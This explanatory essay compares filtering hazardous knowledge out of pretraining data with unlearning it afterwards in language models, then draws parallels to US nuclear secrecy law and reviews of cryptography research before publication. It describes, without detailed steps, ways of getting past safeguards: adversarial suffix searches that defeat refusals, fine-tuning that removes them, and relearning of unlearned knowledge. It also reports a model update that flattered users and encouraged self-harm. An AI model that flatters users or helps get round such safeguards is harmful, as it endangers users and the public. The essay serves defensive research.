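# Filtering hazardous knowledge before training versus removing it afterwards

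## Two ways to keep a language model from knowing something dangerous

Pretraining data filtering and unlearning are two methods of keeping hazardous knowledge out of a language model. Filtering removes selected text from the training data before the model trains on it. Unlearning changes a model that is already trained so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the hazardous knowledge. The concern is mostly that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and sometimes with cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

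### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program has the model predict the next token (roughly a short word or part of one) in a piece of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this across an enormous collection of text. The research models built for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering, have 6.9 billion weights, were trained on 550 billion tokens, and are small by commercial standards.

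A language model picks up knowledge about viruses as it learns to predict text about them. That knowledge is spread across weights that also serve other purposes, so developers can't remove it by deleting a file.

Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They also use it for refusal training, in which the model learns to decline harmful requests from examples that pair such requests with polite refusals. Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard, but it leaves the hazardous knowledge largely intact. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues begin their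 own paper by citing Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) put two hazardous questions, one on biology and one on computer security, to a publicly available model with 34 billion weights. The model refused both. They then ran an automated search for a string of nonsense text to add to each question, which got the model to start answering in fewer than 50 steps. Two questions are a small sample, but there is little dispute that refusals can be bypassed. Training on a small number of harmful examples is also enough to remove them, according to the survey of evidence by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. This makes it appealing to target the knowledge itself, because if a model does not know how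 to make a weapon, it matters much less whether someone can get past its refusals.

### Filtering the text or changing the weights

To filter hazardous knowledge, a developer screens every document before training, using a tool such as a list of suspicious terms or a small classifier trained to recognise the subject, and drops the documents it flags. O'Brien and colleagues report that their screening took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as hazardous. Only organisations that pretrain their own models can filter this way, which excludes nearly everyone who uses, adapts or studies language models.

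Unlearning starts with a trained model. The developer gathers a forget set of material the model should not know and a retain set of material it should still know, then trains the model further to worsen its performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. When Li and colleagues tuned RMU, the unlearning method published with their benchmark, they tried runs of 150 to 500 weight updates. Anyone with the weights can apply unlearning at any time, including after a new danger is discovered or a customer's fine-tuning restores unwanted knowledge.

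Unlearning also lets a company keep the original model for vetted virologists and security researchers while giving the public the unlearned copy. With filtering, the company would have to pay for a second pretraining run to get an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead giving trusted users a filtered model that can consult a database of the sensitive literature.

In 2024, Li and colleagues favoured unlearning, partly because someone could reintroduce filtered-out information by fine-tuning. In 2026, Tse and colleagues ranked filtering among the most durable defences available and described unlearning as easy to undo. They disagree less than it seems, because Tse and colleagues are writing about models whose weights are public, while Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and can unlearn just before serving the model. Li and colleagues say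 explicitly that their approach does not deal with relearning in models with public weights.

The two methods share a target. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning research by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the ideal result as the model a developer would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set. If *p\** is the set of probabilities that ideal model gives to its possible answers, and *p* is the same for a candidate model, then unlearning is a search among the models a given method can reach for the one that minimizes the distance *D*(*p*, *p\**). Filtering would also produce the ideal model if the filter caught everything, so unlearning tries to approximate a filtered model after training, with less compute than retraining would take.

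### Leakage, collateral loss and verification

Whether either method has worked comes down to three tests.

Leakage is hazardous knowledge that remains in the model after filtering or unlearning, or that someone can restore. A filter leaks when it misses documents, or when the model pieces together a dangerous fact from harmless ones that the filter rightly let through. Casper and colleagues list this second possibility as an open question. Unlearning leaks when it suppresses knowledge without removing it. Researchers test for this with relearning, in which they fine-tune the altered model and measure how much training it takes for the knowledge to return. If a handful of examples is enough, the knowledge was probably never removed. A model can also read a hazardous document that someone pastes into its prompt. This isn't leakage, because the knowledge was never in the weights, but the distinction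 may not matter to the user.

Collateral loss is useful knowledge removed along with the hazardous kind. Vaccine makers, for example, need to know how pathogens spread, and Li and colleagues note that most knowledge of computer security serves both attack and defence. Researchers usually estimate the loss by giving the model general tests before and after, with particular attention to subjects closely related to the hazardous one. The choice of tests matters because a general score can hold steady while performance in a related subject collapses.

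Verification concerns how well anyone can check the first two. The obvious evidence for checking filtering is the training data and the developer's record of what it removed, but developers seldom publish either. The ideal way to check unlearning is to compare the result with Ren and colleagues' retrained model, but hardly anyone will build one, because unlearning is meant to avoid that expense. In practice, checkers question the model and try to break the safeguard, though a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail too.

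Ren and colleagues also distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress it. After suppression, the model may still encode the material but behaves as if it didn't. They suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas privacy law may require deletion. Suppressing harmful knowledge does seem enough for a model on a company's own servers, but that position is much harder to defend once outsiders have the weights.

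### Why open weights raise the stakes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer of a closed model can therefore also protect it by screening questions and answers, checking who its customers are, watching for patterns of abuse and closing accounts. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the filtering study, argues in its article *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible protection only where the developer has this kind of control. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening.

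The developer also cannot take back a copy of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but existing copies would have kept working.

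One skilled team can remove a safeguard from an open model and post the result, and Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users then need only download the altered version. Casper and colleagues report that developers have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards. The largest models are a partial exception for now because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

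A developer who releases a model's weights controls little beyond what those weights contain at release. Tse and colleagues argue for filtering on the grounds that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". A downstream user can still teach the model that capability, however. Casper and colleagues write that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Researchers therefore speak of tamper resistance, meaning how much effort someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard, and do not promise tamper-proofing. Filtering also does little to stop a model from using hazardous information in documents it is given. EleutherAI's filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on biology questions when they were given the relevant abstract.

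There is also little time. According to the second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that gap held, then sometime in 2026 open models reached the level that had worried the companies in 2025.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

Testing directly whether a model knows how to make a weapon would require a list of weapon-making questions and correct answers, which would itself be hazardous. Researchers therefore test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close enough to the dangerous kind that a model with one probably has the other.

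The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It cost more than $200,000 to make and has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,987 of them on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Despite the name, it has no nuclear or radiological section. The first release had 4,157 questions, so scores from early papers may not match later ones exactly.

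Academics and technical consultants first sketched how an attacker in each field would proceed, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know along the way. They sorted knowledge into three bands: general science, which a model should keep; a middle band; and information too dangerous to publish. The benchmark's questions come from the middle band. Each concerns a precursor, a near neighbour or a component of something in the dangerous band, such as one part of a working cyberweapon.

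At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. To keep dangerous items out, the team also dropped any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive, had two further experts review each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and went through US export-control rules with outside lawyers.

This screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private. They tested a model with about 7 billion weights before and after unlearning, and both times it scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This is the best direct evidence that scores on the public questions track hazardous knowledge, but it comes from one model in one subject, and 122 questions allow only a fairly coarse measurement.

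Each question offers four answers, so a model that has none of the relevant knowledge and picks at random scores 25% on average. Anyone trying to remove the knowledge aims to bring the score down to that level. Random guessing should score between about 22.6% and 27.4% on the 1,273 biology questions 95% of the time, and between roughly 21% and 29% on the 408 chemistry questions. If a model has learned a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The 7-billion-weight model began at 63.7% in biology, which implies that it had learned about half the answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 82.2%, which implies about three-quarters. These estimates are crude, partly because the wording of some questions gives the answer away.

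A high score is, by itself, only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. Many of the biology questions come from openly available papers, which the model may have memorised. Picking the right answer out of four is also easier than producing it unprompted, and the test doesn't measure whether a model could give timely help to someone working on a real project. O'Brien and colleagues add that helping with biological weapons may require skills the benchmark doesn't test, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

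Some critics argue that the main obstacle for would-be attackers has always been getting equipment and materials, not knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce this obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. Their reply is reasonable, but it is about the future, and WMDP scores can't show whether it is right.

A low WMDP score is harder to interpret for an unlearned model than for a filtered one. Li and colleagues hold that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That is the natural reading for a filtered model, because the text was not there to learn from. But they also grant that a model can have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. An unlearned model could score 25%, which is chance level, either because the knowledge is gone or because it is still in the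 weights but no longer reaches the output.

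## Nuclear secrets classified from the moment they exist

The United States has tried both approaches on human readers, keeping knowledge of nuclear weapons secret at the source and trying to recall some of it after releasing it. Since 1946 a legal category called Restricted Data has covered such knowledge from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Officials and lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". Other government information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it should.

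Nuclear secrecy began before the law required it. In *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist, a former classification officer, traces it to 1940, when physicists in America began withholding their own papers on uranium for fear of helping Nazi Germany. One of those papers reported that a common material would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to an alternative they never had enough of. Withholding the paper probably helped, though nobody can know what the Germans would have done with it. But a Soviet expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the work had become secret.

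### What "all data" covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", plus all data on making fissionable material and using it to produce power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of atomic energy, decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 added weapon design to the definition and changed some of the terms for materials and energy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page still gives the 1954 definition.

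The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946, and the final Act restricted nearly everything.

The definition of Restricted Data isn't limited to data that the government owns or paid for. Quist points out that a private person without a security clearance may therefore create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. Although the Act doesn't forbid anyone to have the idea, it forbids passing it to people who aren't authorized to receive it. Until 1969, the penalties for doing so with intent to harm the country included death.

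It is less clear that Congress meant to go this far. In *About the blog*, on the site Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls the definition deliberately expansive, since it covers more than the data a government produces or a classifier finds dangerous. But he is more cautious in a passage of his book quoted in Physics World's review, where he writes that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret. McMahon had presented the fixed definition as a limit on officials, who could remove data from the category but never enlarge it.

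In practice, officials have softened the rule. Under notices from 1967 and 1972, research on new ways of separating isotopes could stay unclassified until it showed reasonable promise of producing useful quantities of material. Department of Energy regulations issued in 1998 and revised in 2018 required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing before the department treated privately generated information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. The law classifies private work automatically, but someone still has to notice the work and make a ruling.

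### How information leaves the category

The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers in 1977, can declassify Restricted Data outright. The 1954 Act made this easier by requiring officials to find only that publication would pose no "undue risk", rather than that it would do no harm to national security. Quist reads the change as a deliberate shift towards openness, made because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The law also requires the department to keep reviewing Restricted Data for more material to release.

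Some data leaves the category but stays classified. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section that follows it, the Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move information about the military use of weapons, such as stockpile numbers and storage sites, into a category that officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. The change lets military personnel handle the information with ordinary military clearances. If the two departments disagree about publishing it, the President decides.

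For a long time officials could not reverse outright declassification, because they read the Act as giving them no power to reclassify Restricted Data. They released a great deal of it between 1955 and 1978. Quist writes that some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than anyone had expected, and that India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the worry. In 1981 Congress let the department restrict some nuclear information that was formally unclassified. An official policy review that began in 1995 criticized this halfway category. It recommended keeping sensitive scientific information classified in the first place, and changing the Act so that officials could reclassify what they had released.

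The department asked Congress for that power in August 2011, according to a list of official documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy. An amendment of January 2013 gave it a narrower power. Officials may now return weapon design information from Formerly Restricted Data to Restricted Data, and may do the same with information about foreign nuclear programmes that had moved to another classified category. All of this information had stayed classified, so the amendment lets the department tighten control over existing secrets but not reclassify information that has become public.

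### *United States v. Progressive*

Quist knows of only one case in which the government sued a private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret. In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was working on. He then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent it to the Department of Energy for an accuracy check.

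Officials replied within days that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication. The order was a prior restraint, meaning that it blocked material before it was published. American courts strongly presume that such orders are unconstitutional.

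Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) sets out both sides' arguments. The government argued that the article contained a core of previously unpublished information, and that in any case it could censor even public information that became dangerous "when drawn together, synthesized and collated". The physicist Hans Bethe, a government witness, swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article, but a defence expert had used one of Bethe's own published articles as a source. The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the material, that other nations either had it or could get it, and that a court should not censor on conjecture in peacetime.

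Warren sided with the government on the facts. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public record. He thought that even where the pieces were public, it took skill to recognise the relevant ones and put them together. He worried that the article might save a medium-sized nation time by offering it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example of a blind alley, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of an equation, an oversight that no other nuclear physicist spotted for about a year. He didn't believe that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists.

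Warren then weighed the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but later judges could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk". The argument is powerful, perhaps too powerful, because it would justify almost any censorship if the feared harm were large enough. Warren did not estimate how likely annihilation was, and the government claimed only that publication would make the spread of hydrogen bombs more likely or earlier.

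Before ruling, Warren tried to avoid an injunction. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered the parties a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, to go through the disputed passages. The Federation had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict. The parties did not agree to mediate, and in late March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

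The injunction lasted about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed reports on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and in June Judge Warren ruled that the mistake did not put them in the public domain. Scientists at another government laboratory complained to a senator that officials' court statements had confirmed that Morland's article was substantially right, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. The Department of Energy classified the scientists' letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it anyway. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter explaining what he had worked out from public sources. A newspaper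 in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September.

The government then dropped the case because it had no secret left to protect. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The Justice Department announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone.

No higher court ever decided whether the government may classify an idea that a private citizen pieces together from public sources. Parker (2009) maintains in an encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification, but it is weak precedent because a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the more practical question of whether the government leaked the secret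 itself by trying to suppress the article. Morland's theory was already plausible, and the lawsuit gave readers good reason to think it was correct. The Federation's list of documents includes a 2011 revision of the Energy Department's "No Comment" policy on classified information that has already become public.

### Working the secret out again

Fifteen years before the lawsuit, the government had tested for itself whether outsiders could reconstruct withheld knowledge, in a project called the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, published newly declassified records of the project. The name came from intelligence analysts. They had wondered which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons, and after France tested a bomb in 1960, they began asking about the "Nth".

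In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon. They could use published literature and unclassified technical help, including computers, but no classified information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team and its oversight committee could communicate only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal that the physicists were on the right track.

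The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it lasted until the end of 1966 and took about three person-years. A hypothetical test of the design followed in April 1967. After Dobson and Selden's last briefing, the laboratory's James Frank told them that the weapon would have worked. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious, noting that the original report includes a critique by two reviewers that is so heavily censored that outsiders can't tell how serious their objections were.

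Even with that doubt, the experiment is strong evidence that withholding official documents only delays others from gaining the knowledge in them. It doesn't show that anyone could have done it, though. All three physicists ranked in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs, and when asked at a briefing whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not. Unlike the wartime scientists, the three knew that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on twenty years of published research on related subjects. The team's report also listed "possible security leaks" that its members had come across at the laboratory and in print, so they may not have been fully cut off from secret information. And they believed that they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb in the same way, without testing.

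Building a weapon also takes more than a paper design. Frank told his audiences that people after the war had imagined the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work alongside others who already know how. The experiment's cost estimate for the plants to produce weapon material was $60 million in 1960s money, with several hundred staff to run them. The National Security Archive still regards access to such material as the largest obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons.

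The born-secret rule applied to the experiment from its first day. Any design the physicists produced would be Restricted Data, so they needed top-level clearances to work with their own ideas. When the Energy Department later released the report, its reviewers removed the bibliography, even though every work in it was unclassified. The removal fits the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that a selection of harmless publications can be sensitive because of who selected them and why.

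### What the rule costs

Private publishers and companies have mostly complied when the government asked them to withhold information or stop research. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb that Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission granted four companies permits for private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, then asked them to stop, and all four did. The companies had broken no rule, but the subject they had invested in turned out to be too sensitive for private work. Nobody knows what they would have invented.

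Secrecy has also slowed the government's own research. The best-documented examples come from the wartime bomb project, before the 1946 Act, and involve compartmentalisation, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had led the campaign to withhold papers in 1940, told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could make enough uranium for a bomb. They learned this from British colleagues in mid-1941. Szilard claimed that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe, though he detested the Army's rules and may have overstated their effect.

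A second case is supported by more than Szilard's account. The Navy began developing a method of enriching uranium before 1942, and the head of the bomb project knew about its pilot plant by December 1942. The project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, at least two scientists had by then broken the rules to pass the idea along. An Army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week.

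Over-classification is harder to measure, but some examples are clear. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) showed that reviewers had blacked out Cold War figures for American missiles, including the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that four Secretaries of Defense had announced publicly. The reviewers had even censored tables from a Defense Secretary's published report to Congress. Censoring published information protects nothing and makes the classification system look foolish to the people who have to apply it.

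Supporters of the rule can reply that the bomb is a special case. D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with Wellerstein, says the category rests on the idea that the threat is so singular that keeping it secret requires its own legal construction. Critics of secrecy concede a good deal of this. The National Security Archive, which works to get documents released, finds it hard to fault the judgement that weapon designs deserve special protection. Quist counts six major reviews of the department's information controls since 1988, all of which essentially agreed that even some unclassified nuclear information needs protection. The serious disagreement is about how far the category should extend beyond weapon design.

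### Recalling what had already been released

In the 1990s federal agencies began declassifying old records in bulk, often without reading every page, and released some nuclear secrets along with them. Congress responded in 1998 with an amendment that stopped automatic declassification until the government had a plan for catching Restricted Data. A second amendment a year later extended the search to records that were already public. Both are known as Kyl-Lott, after their sponsors. The Federation of American Scientists called the 1998 amendment a major setback to declassification programmes that had been working well.

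The Department of Energy (1999) first reviewed files with known leaks and found about 14,890 pages of documents that should have stayed secret. Its *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) covered far more records and found about 40 classified pages. Later results rose and fell, according to two notices from the Federation of American Scientists, *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) and Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006). The last row of the table comes from the department's *Twenty-Fifth Report* (2007).

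| Date of report or notice | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | about 948,000 | about 14,890 | 1 in 64 |
| December 1999 | about 52 million | about 40 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| July 2006 | over 2.5 million | 9 | 1 in 280,000 |
| September 2006 | over 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |

The rates differ by a factor of about 20,000, which suggests that the secrets were clustered. A low average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular box of files contains. "Examined" also overstates how closely the pages were checked. The department's security director said in 2001 that contractors had sampled about 200 million pages, looked more closely at about 107 million, and set aside about 30 million for page-by-page reading. Wrong labels made the search harder. In the 2007 batch, 307 of the 515 documents containing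 secrets had improper classification markings.

By August 2006 the department had surveyed about 204 million pages, spent nearly $22 million and withdrawn 6,640 pages, according to Burr. That is about $3,300 per page withdrawn. The 6,640 pages are fewer than the 14,890 in the first report, so the total presumably excludes that batch or counts pages differently. Most of the 6,640 pages held Formerly Restricted Data, such as old weapon numbers and locations, rather than designs.

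The Department of Energy withdrew harmless pages along with secret ones. The 515 documents it withdrew in 2007 ran to 9,191 pages, about seven-eighths of which contained nothing classified. To secure the nine pages in the July 2006 notice, it removed seven reels of microfilm holding 2,100 pages of non-sensitive material, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted in *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*.

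The department defended the recall by arguing that official documents are more useful to a foreign weapons programme than other sources, because they can confirm what it has guessed or stolen. It also argued that old designs matter most because they are the simplest, and so the most likely choice for a first weapon. Burr called the effort to retrieve design information "understandable", but he doubted that adversaries would have found it among so many archived documents, and wished the reviewers had concentrated on truly sensitive material.

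Neither side can show whether the recall worked. In its first report, the department found compelling evidence of only one case in which a researcher had obtained and used the released secrets, which concerned where the United States had deployed weapons in the early 1950s. It found no direct evidence that anyone had used the second batch, although those documents had been open to the public for one to four years. Anyone could have copied them in that time without leaving a trace, and any copies would remain after the originals were withdrawn.

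The search rules are still in force. A law of 18 December 2025 moved them to a new place in the U.S. Code, under the title *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*. Agencies must still read old records page by page before declassifying them, unless a record is highly unlikely to hold nuclear secrets. The department now reports to Congress on new leaks every two years instead of every quarter. The government's plan must state how far agencies will rely on automated declassification.

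## Disputes over reviewing research before publication

The born-secret rule covers nuclear weapons and little else. No law automatically makes university research in other fields secret, so when results worry the government, officials have to persuade the researchers to hold back or find some other law that applies. In December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) issued a report that covered nuclear Restricted Data and two newer problems, secret patents and academic research on codes. The dispute over codes led to a presidential directive on university research in 1985. It still limited what officials could do in 2011, when two influenza papers alarmed the government's advisers.

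### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. Until the 1970s, few people outside the agency worked on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers at Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

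Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, gives several reasons why the NSA worried about open research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency couldn't break, or notice that their existing codes were weak. Published work might also help them attack American codes, and the United States kept its encryption equipment in use for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

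In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that presenting several cryptography papers at its next symposium might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The government classed cryptography with defence uses as a munition, so explaining it in public could arguably count as exporting arms. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The institute went ahead with the presentations. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would have to support the work if anyone was prosecuted, but nobody was. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

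The government had firmer legal ground with patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to forbid Davida to disclose the principles of the device to anyone except federal agents. The penalty for disobeying was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons or end date, and didn't say whether Davida could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

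The NSA also tried to influence which research got funded. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university research, agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for comment, but kept the right to decide what to fund. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the best-known public-key system. He wrote that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both talk to the NSA about funding instead.

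The NSF funded both researchers itself. Adleman's grant required him to show the NSF any result that might need classifying, and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rejected this wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms, Rivest received the grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

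### A voluntary review and one dissent

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a way to meet the NSA's concerns without hampering research or free speech. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper but rejected it, partly because they couldn't tell how much secrecy was necessary. They had not sought security clearances, so they had to take the agency's account of the danger as a working assumption.

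The group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, "to the extent feasible", any changes or delays it wanted. In practice the standard was the agency's own judgement of what would harm national security. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or do what the agency asked.

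Davida was the only member of the group who rejected the plan. In a minority report against any restraint, he argued that reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the government needed controls.

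By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA objected to two, and in both cases the agency and the authors reached a settlement that satisfied everyone. The process therefore did little to hinder research, at least for the authors who took part. The agency still worried that others might read a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough before the NSA had finished reviewing it, either because the author declined to submit it or because a journal had already sent it to reviewers.

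Wallerstein gives good reasons to doubt that the scheme would work elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography every day and could judge what a paper meant. Few other sciences have a government agency in that position.

A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that civilian cryptography kept advancing despite the restrictions. It also warned that poorly protected civilian communications were themselves becoming a threat to national security. That warning has held up well, since public-key cryptography now protects online banking and shopping. In the late 1970s the NSA had focused on how foreign governments might use such research, but civilian defenders turned out to need it at least as much.

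### The 1985 directive

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded in 1982 that policies of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to damage security. The panel also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

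President Reagan took a similar position on 21 September 1985 in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189. The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not proprietary research or industrial development. In a statement six days later, the White House (1985) promised that the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)* explains that the government is to use classification where national security requires control.

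This ruled out most of the intermediate options that the NSA and the NSF had been negotiating over. Officials could classify a project, but they were not supposed to put special restrictions on unclassified work. It is simplest to classify a project before awarding the grant, but that is also when officials know least about what the research will find.

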